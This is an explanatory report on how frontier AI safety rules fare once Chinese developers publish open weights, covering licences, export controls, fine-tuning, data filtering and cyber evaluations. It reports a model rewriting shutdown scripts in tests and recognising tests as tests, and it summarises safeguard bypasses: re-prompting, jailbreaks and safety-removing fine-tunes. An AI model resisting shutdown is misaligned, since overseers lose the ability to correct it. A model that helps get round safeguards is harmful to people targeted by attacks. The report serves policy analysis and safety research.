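# Safety Regulation of Frontier AI and China's Open-Weight Models

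## Open weights, frontier safety rules and the Chinese developers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese companies have published most of the strongest ones since 2025, and the best of these now trail the best closed American models by a few months. Over the same period, governments and companies have drawn up safety rules for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They wrote those rules mostly for developers that keep their models on their own servers and are under the jurisdiction of the regulator's courts. A Chinese company that publishes its weights lets others run the model on their own servers, and those courts may have no jurisdiction over the company.

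### Weights, downloads and hosted services

A language model reads text as a string of small units called tokens, computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the string and repeats. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in this computation. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how far its predictions are off, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next predictions more accurate. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Alibaba trained one 2025 model on 36 trillion tokens. When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights and some freely available software therefore has a working copy of the model.

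The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. They would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running a model of that size is harder than storing it, because it requires a bank of specialised chips. Few individuals own such hardware, but companies, universities and governments can rent it. Many Chinese developers reduce the cost of running their models with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of the weights to process each token.

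Most people never handle weights. They use a hosted service, such as a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which sends their request to a model on the provider's machines and returns the answer. The provider sees every request and can filter what goes in and out, close an account, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one. Such filters and monitoring, known as guardrails, run outside the model, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights, but the download does include whatever the model learned in training, including any learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

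Users can reach the same model through an API or by downloading its weights, on quite different terms. According to its documentation for the V4 models, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek (2026) applies its terms of service to people who use the API, while people who download the weights need accept only the MIT License, a short standard text that permits almost any use. Companies other than the developer can also host the model. The American chip company NVIDIA offers V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, from its own servers under its own trial terms, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. A popular open-weight model may therefore have dozens of hosts, whose guardrails range from careful to nonexistent.

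"Open weight" is a weaker claim than "open source". *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of the Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), notes that many people reserve "open source" for models whose developers also share the training data and code, which few do. An outsider with only the weights can use and change a model but cannot rebuild it or check what data it was trained on. Common usage ignores this distinction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls V4 open source because anyone may download, use and modify it. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called Kimi K3 open source on 18 July 2026, nine days before its weights were available to download.

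The two terms also differ on licensing, because open source in the strict sense requires a licence that leaves users free. The licence of Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name, as Willison records. Z.ai released its large model GLM-5.3 under its own licence, which requires organisations with yearly revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash* carries the standard MIT licence. Users can therefore tell little from a model family's label about what they may do with a particular model in it.

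### Fine-tuning, derivatives and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing requests.

A derivative is a model made by altering, merging or compressing another model's weights. Derivatives can themselves have derivatives, and the original developer may not know that any of them exist.

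Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that the first gains some of the second's abilities. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which Luong describes as cheaper to run. Distillation requires only a model's outputs, so it also works on closed models. The White House and the leading American laboratories accuse Chinese companies of using it on the laboratories' closed models.

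### What frontier safety rules ask of a developer

Some frontier safety rules are statutes, some are codes that companies sign, and some are policies that companies write for themselves. They differ in whom they cover and in the penalties for breaking them, but they impose similar duties.

Before release, the developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems, and publish a safety framework. In the framework, the developer commits in advance to certain tests, names the results it would treat as unacceptable, and says what it will do if it gets them. Publishing the framework lets outsiders later compare the company's conduct with its promises. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, hosts one fairly typical framework. It covers how to staff and fund the tests, when the company expects its models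 to reach higher tiers of risk, which safety and security measures it will take, what it will report on each model, and what events force a revision of the framework.

The rules also require the developer to protect the weights from outside hackers and its own staff, because a thief who copied them would have the model without its guardrails.

Other duties begin once the public has access. The developer monitors how people use the model for signs of abuse or of failures that testing missed, and reports serious incidents to an authority. METR's example adds access for independent external evaluators at this stage. The developer should also be able to correct, restrict or withdraw the model. This is technically simple for a hosted model, because every user depends on the copy that the company runs, and a change to that copy reaches all of them at once.

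### The Chinese developers and their models

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models. They include startups, a non-profit research academy in Beijing, and large companies such as Tencent, Baidu and Huawei.

The startup DeepSeek made Chinese open models famous. It released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and the finished V4-Pro on 13 August, according to its release notes (DeepSeek, 2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and the smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active.

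Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. Its newest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is K3 with a much larger amount of further training, according to the company's Kimi blog. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 in October 2026 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The model was then available only as a hosted service. Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

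Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. IT之家 reported that the company had first spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, produces Qwen, the most widely adapted model family. Many Qwen models are open, but the latest flagship is not, so "Chinese model" and "open-weight model" are not interchangeable terms. Alibaba launched that flagship, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without releasing its weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). The company said that smaller Qwen4 models would arrive soon (EconoTimes, *Alibaba Says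 Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests*, 2026).

MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, concentrates on coding and on models that carry out long tasks with software tools. M2.5 is the latest of its open models in Luong's survey of March 2026. These models are much smaller than the flagships of the other four developers, with 230 billion parameters in total and ten billion active at a time.

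DeepSeek made V4 available through its API and published the weights on the same day. Moonshot sold access to K3 and K3.1 Pro first and published the weights of each a week or two later. During that interval, the public can use the model, but only the developer has the weights, so publishing them is a separate decision with its own date.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Chinese laboratories were behind their American competitors when they turned to open models. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese developers began by building on Llama, the open-weight model family of the American company Meta.

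DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, on 20 January 2025. It came close to the best American systems at far lower cost. The release alarmed investors, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, without the limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use that it had placed on its V3 model a month earlier. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that users adopted these models because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough, even where better models existed.

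Other Chinese developers followed within months. Alibaba released Qwen3 under another permissive licence. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July. By 4 December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare and rate models' answers. Meinhardt and colleagues themselves note that developers can tune a model to please these voters. The exact order is therefore not very reliable, but tuning is a less likely explanation for 22 releases ranking above the best American open model.

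DeepSeek's V4 drew a calmer reaction in April 2026. Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who assessed it for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought it was probably the best open model available but saw no sign that China was closing the gap. He noted that DeepSeek's own paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, made a bigger impression. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for web-interface coding, a first for a Chinese model according to The Wire China. On 17 July, at a large AI conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to promote open source while what he called a "rare, historic opportunity" lasted, but he also warned about AI's advance. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that Moonshot put the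 full weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 July, together with a technical report and some of its training software. Anyone with enough chips could then run K3 without Moonshot.

### How far the models have spread

Evidence of adoption usually comes from Hugging Face, where Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models in September 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on the site between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers' models for 15.8%. About two-thirds of downloads went to models from neither group. Of the new fine-tuned or otherwise derived models uploaded in September 2025, 63% were built on Chinese models. According to Luong, Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the site by 23 March 2026.

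These numbers measure the movement of files. A download counts once whether it is an automated repeat, an abandoned test or the single copy from which a company serves a million customers. Derivatives are a better sign that somebody did some work, but the total counts an experiment with no users the same as a model inside a bank's software. Copies shared outside the site do not appear in its statistics. People can run open models on any machine that is powerful enough, so the developer does not have the full picture and, as Meinhardt and colleagues say, no central source does.

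DeepSeek published a summary of its safety policy on 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the policy acknowledges that the company has less control over how others use a model once its weights are out, and that the guardrails on its servers do not go with the weights. Before publishing any model, DeepSeek therefore plans to test it without those guardrails, while the company still has the only copy. The duties to monitor use, correct faults and withdraw a dangerous model apply later, and they are written for a developer that controls its model. Publication ends that control, and a regulator cannot restore it by ordering the developer to act.

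## What a regulator loses when weights are published

Publishing weights is irreversible because nobody can recall or alter every copy that other people hold. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer can delete its download page the next day, but each copy works as well as the original without any connection to the developer, and its holder can make more.

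In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a better version, but people could keep using the faulty one.

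### Weak safeguards, secrecy and high capability

People often run irreversibility together with other complaints about open-weight models, and those complaints have different remedies.

Any model can have weak safeguards. A developer can strengthen them for every user of a hosted model, but once the weights are published, it can do so only in the copies it runs itself.

Lack of transparency is a separate problem from the release of weights. A company can publish its weights without disclosing its training data or safety tests, and a company with a closed model can report on both in detail. A disclosure rule can fix a lack of transparency, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

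The more capable a model is, the more it matters that its release cannot be undone. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025 and found that some were about 400 times as large as others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a gap that wide suggests very different risks. Nobody can recall any of the ten, which hardly matters for a small model that summarises emails but does matter for one that can do serious harm, or one whose harmful abilities are discovered only after release.

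### The duties one by one

The usual duties of a frontier developer fare differently once the weights are public.

| Duty | Hosted model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer tests the model with its guardrails | Survives, but the tests must also cover the model without guardrails and after fine-tuning |
| Documentation | The developer describes the model, its tests and its known risks | Survives, and other companies that build on the model rely on it |
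| Outside evaluation | Evaluators need the developer's cooperation | Survives, and evaluators can work without permission |
| Protecting the weights | The developer guards them against theft | Ends, because anyone may have them |
| Incident reporting | The developer can check its own records | Weakens, because most use leaves no record with the developer |
| Identifying users | The developer can vet its customers | Ends for downloaded copies |
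| Monitoring use | The developer sees every request | Ends for downloaded copies |
| Correction | One change reaches every user | Ends, except that the developer can offer a new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Ends |

Testing before release matters more when weights are published, because it is the last step at which a bad result can stop the release. Özcan and colleagues report that the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models states that open-weight models are hard to monitor, and already encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

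A developer can also gather some evidence from real use before it gives up control. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which the developer gives the public limited access and watches for surprises before publishing the weights. Moonshot follows this pattern, whatever its reasons, when it sells access to a new Kimi model for a week or two before release, but even two weeks is a short time to discover an unexpected kind of misuse.

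Incident reporting becomes patchy. Suppose a company in Brazil fine-tunes a Chinese model, a second company builds a customer-service program on the result, and the program gives a user dangerous medical advice. The Chinese developer has no record of the conversation and may never hear about it. Even if it does, it may not be able to tell whether its own training or later changes caused the fault. Casper and colleagues point out that such long supply chains make it harder to decide who is accountable. Reports that do reach the developer can still help it improve its next model.

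After a model's weights are published, people who downloaded them can choose whether to switch to a safer version. DeepSeek replaced the April 2026 preview of V4-Pro with a finished version in August, and outside testing found it substantially safer than the preview. DeepSeek can move users of its own service to the new version, but anyone who downloaded the preview can keep using it.

Regulators can recover part of what they lose if they place duties on the companies that host published models for paying customers. A host can monitor its customers much as the developer of a closed model can, but it cannot monitor people who run the model on their own machines. Licence terms are a poor substitute for monitoring. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade military use.

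Some proposed duties can be met only if the developer controls the model. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the Office of Rep. Lieu argued for an off switch in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*. An off switch works only if someone controls every running copy, and nobody does once the weights are published.

### What the United States ordered in June 2026

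The American government used something close to an off switch that summer. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, explains that the department uses such letters to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer the two models to a foreign person. The requirement covered foreign persons anywhere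 in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and the product was available to hundreds of millions of people. They all lost access within hours. The shutdown also affected software that used the models in the background, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to search their internal tools for such connections.

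The department acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, likened the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or pull the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and reported that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

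The government then relaxed the restriction in steps. A second letter on 26 June allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The same day, at the government's request, another developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners. Albergotti and Smith (2026) identify it as OpenAI in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

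Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's weights or source code, so it is a stretch to call the exchange an export. The order still worked in practice. The government was able to stop access, readmit selected users and obtain a fix because Anthropic controlled the only copies of the weights.

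### The same order applied to downloaded weights

Suppose the department had sent the same letter about Kimi K3 in August 2026, a few weeks after Moonshot published the weights. Suppose also that Moonshot obeyed in full, leaving aside whether an American order binds a company in Beijing. It would close its service to foreigners and delete the weights from its Hugging Face page. People who used K3 through Moonshot's website would lose access, just as Fable 5's users did.

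Everyone who already had the weights would still have them. The department could write to the American companies that host K3, and most would probably comply, but it could not reach people who had copied the file to their own servers, because no register of them exists. An exemption for trusted partners would achieve little, since the people it left out might already have the model. Moonshot could train a better classifier and publish that too, but the users who most needed screening could decline to install it.

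American export law also largely stops applying to weights once they are public. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the largest models on the control list, in a rule that the Trump administration later dropped. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes a clause of that rule that excluded any model whose weights were already "published".

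Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* observed that Moonshot had released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence around June and that Z.ai had followed days later with the weights of GLM-5.2. The article concluded that an export control could provide "friction and time". That is a fair description of what the order could do about abilities that open-weight models did not yet have. But by Anthropic's account, a Chinese model could already produce the demonstration that prompted the order.

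### How safeguards fare after release

Safeguards trained into a model's weights do not hold up well once the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues write that fine-tuning can bypass them at minimal cost and effort. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken safeguards, and standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that adapts a model to its clinical notes may make it less safe without knowing.

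Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, gives an unusually direct measurement of what guardrails contribute. It covers the finished August version of V4-Pro. Concordia AI, which evaluates AI risks in China, designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and had no right to change or veto the findings. The testers sent requests to the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with the April preview, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They examined cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and also tried to get around the safeguards.

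The most striking result concerns loss of control. V4-Pro rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases when tested without guardrails, compared with 12% with them. This failure doesn't require a malicious user, so an honest company that downloads the weights and adds no guardrails may face the higher rate.

Concordia AI found that V4-Pro often recognised the shutdown test as a test, and a model that does so may behave differently in real work. The two percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often V4-Pro would resist shutdown in practice. The gap between them is better evidence that guardrails change its behaviour, although recognising the test could affect that too.

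In the misuse tests, V4-Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk, when the testers adapted their attacks to its defences. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. V4-Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own.

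Because the testers used an API, these figures describe DeepSeek's unmodified weights. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them, so the results without guardrails probably understate how unsafe a deliberately altered copy could be.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Researchers have looked for protections that would withstand a hostile user. One approach is to train a model so that its safeguards are harder to undo by later fine-tuning. How well this works is hard to judge because researchers have used different attacks and different measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some of them with added defences. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work too burdensome for most people.

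A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens leaves the knowledge in place, and fine-tuning can bring it out. If the model never read the relevant texts, an attacker has to teach it the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses before training its language models. The filtered models did poorly on a test of knowledge related to biological threats, even after up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, and their general abilities did not suffer. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

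A casual user is unlikely to assemble 300 million tokens on a specialised subject. But that is a tiny fraction of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained one of its models, and a state laboratory could assemble far more. The result therefore applies mainly to amateurs and small groups.

Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, and they suspect that details of the method matter a great deal. Filtering seems to work best for whole scientific fields. It has worked less well for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. Cybersecurity is particularly hard to filter because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps with what is needed to defend it, so a developer that removed it all would have a worse programming assistant to sell.

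Developers of biological models, which work with genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms, and that ESM3-open's leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its risky abilities. They could not tell how much protection the filter had given because they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

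The same study describes a technique that could let a company publish one version of a model and keep another. During training, the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a small part of the weights, then deletes that part from the version it releases. Trusted users could still have the complete model.

Developers have to filter training data before or during the main training run. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of the run, and may then have to train again from scratch. A regulator that first examines a model just before publication can block the release or ask for more tests, but by then it is too late to ask for a different training set.

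### What publication offers in return

Users have good reason to fear some of the controls a regulator loses, and published weights also make some kinds of oversight easier. They let researchers examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's model-testing body, reports that it evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026, the month of its release. If the model had been available only through DeepSeek's servers, American testers would have had to send their questions there and trust that they were getting the same model as everyone else.

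Local use also protects data, because a bank or hospital that runs the model on its own machines need not send its records to an outside company. Monitoring hosted models reduces privacy. Anthropic, for example, required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A regulator that demands close monitoring is asking companies to keep such records.

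The June shutdown strengthened the case for models that no provider can take away. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Z.ai's response that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Z.ai was advertising its own product, but Palantir, an American defence contractor, also advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate", Lawfare reported. Customers get this security because nobody can withdraw the model, so a government cannot offer it to them and also keep the power to recall a model that proves dangerous.

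### Hardware as a limit

Regulators might regain some control because the largest models need so much hardware. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory would take about 20 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If only a few thousand organisations can run such a model, a government might hope to supervise them.

Chip ownership is a poor measure of who can use a model, however. NVIDIA hosts V4-Pro, and so does Doubleword, whose customers need no special hardware. A customer who wants to avoid a host's guardrails can rent machines and install the model directly. The cloud company knows who pays for the machines but does not ordinarily inspect what runs on them.

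Smaller models, such as V4-Flash and the distilled versions of R1, weaken the hardware limit further. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. Its 27 billion parameters need about 13.5 gigabytes of memory at four bits each. Such models are less capable than the flagships, so someone with only a laptop still can't run the strongest models.

Hardware requirements also do less to prevent tampering than to prevent use. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model takes even more computing power than running it, but only one group has to do it. Once that group shares the altered weights, others can download them without the safeguards, and someone may compress them to run on smaller machines.

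The limit works best against large-scale use. A criminal group that wanted to run thousands of copies of K3 at once would need tens of thousands of H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips with more memory. Few suppliers could provide that many, and an order of that size would be hard to hide from them. A regulator could require those suppliers to check large customers, but one person who rented a cluster for an afternoon would probably escape notice.

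## Added risk and the months between closed and open models

Nobody can recall published weights, but that matters little if the model only helps people do what they could already do. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already pose. Someone who wants to break into a company's network can already use search engines, published hacking tools and older AI models. A new model adds risk to the extent that it lets them attempt more attacks, succeed more often or spend less.

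### The choice of baseline

How much risk a release adds depends on what one compares it with. Kimi K3 is a convenient example because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together just before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model of June 2026, reached step 11 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5.

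Compared with having no AI model, K3 adds a lot of risk. Someone who has got into a small, badly defended network but could not take it over alone now has some chance of doing so. Compared with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, K3 completes six more steps of the attack on average and occasionally finishes it. Compared with the closed American models, K3 seems to add no risk, because they are better at carrying out attacks.

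The comparison with closed models is misleading, however. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or attacking the simulated network. A closed model with its safeguards on may give an attacker much less help than the tests suggest.

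Guardrails on closed models also fail, as Fable 5's did in June, but the provider can then repair them. So anyone who argues that an open-weight release adds no risk because closed models already have the same abilities needs to show that attackers can regularly get past the guardrails and keep doing so after repairs.

### How small additions accumulate

Developers usually prefer to compare a new model with the open models already available. This is reasonable for a decision about a single release, because if Moonshot had kept K3's weights private, everyone would still have had GLM-5.2. But a regulator who judges every release this way can approve a large increase in risk through a series of small ones. If each of ten models raised an unskilled attacker's success rate by a fifth over the previous model, no single increase would look alarming, but the final rate would be about six times the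 starting rate.

Each release also raises the baseline for the next one. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Moonshot published K3 in July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Each developer could compare its model with one only a month or two old.

A regulator can correct for this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of January 2026. That would show how far defenders' position has worsened over the whole series, but not how much blocking the next model would help, so the regulator needs both comparisons.

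### How evaluators measure the lag

Closed models usually reach a new ability first, and open-weight models follow some months later. To measure this capability lag, evaluators give both kinds of model the same tests, find the closed model whose scores the open one matches, and count the months between their releases.

Estimates of the lag vary a good deal. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that, on its index of general capability, the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

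CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that open-weight models are less far behind closed models in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, while its cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

Epoch published its two figures five months apart, which may explain part of the difference between them. The lag also depends on whether it is measured to the day an open-weight model is released or to today's date, because the second measure grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. If an open-weight model matched it on 28 August, the lag would be less than five months at release but about six months by mid-October.

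Evaluators also have to decide whether to count closed models that the public cannot use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so including it can make the measured lag longer. However, defenders without access to such models may get no benefit from them.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to how the models compare on unfamiliar work. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

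These differences make it hard to see a trend. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch's general estimate was about three months in October 2025 and four by May 2026, a change that could easily be noise. The evidence that the lag has shortened is better in cybersecurity, where AISI used similar tests over time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for models from the first half of 2026, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. American laboratories attribute part of the Chinese developers' speed to distillation from closed models.

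A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Epoch AI equated its four-month lag in May 2026 with eight points on its index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month lag matters more when closed models have improved sharply in that time than when they have barely improved. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability since its testing began. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag came from open-weight models that had matched only the closed models of the previous winter, and it warned that the estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April gains.

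### What the cyber evaluations found

AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest need only a technical background, and the eight hardest are for people with at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

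The models did worse on long attacks. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier of cyber ability. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The distinction matters because a person who can keep track of the plan might need the models only for individual steps.

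Price also affects marginal risk. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which helps if success depends on luck but not if every attempt fails at the same step. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

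K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at developing attacks but still had a clear weakness. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most cyber-capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

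GLM-5.3 appears to have crossed that line a month later. An Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

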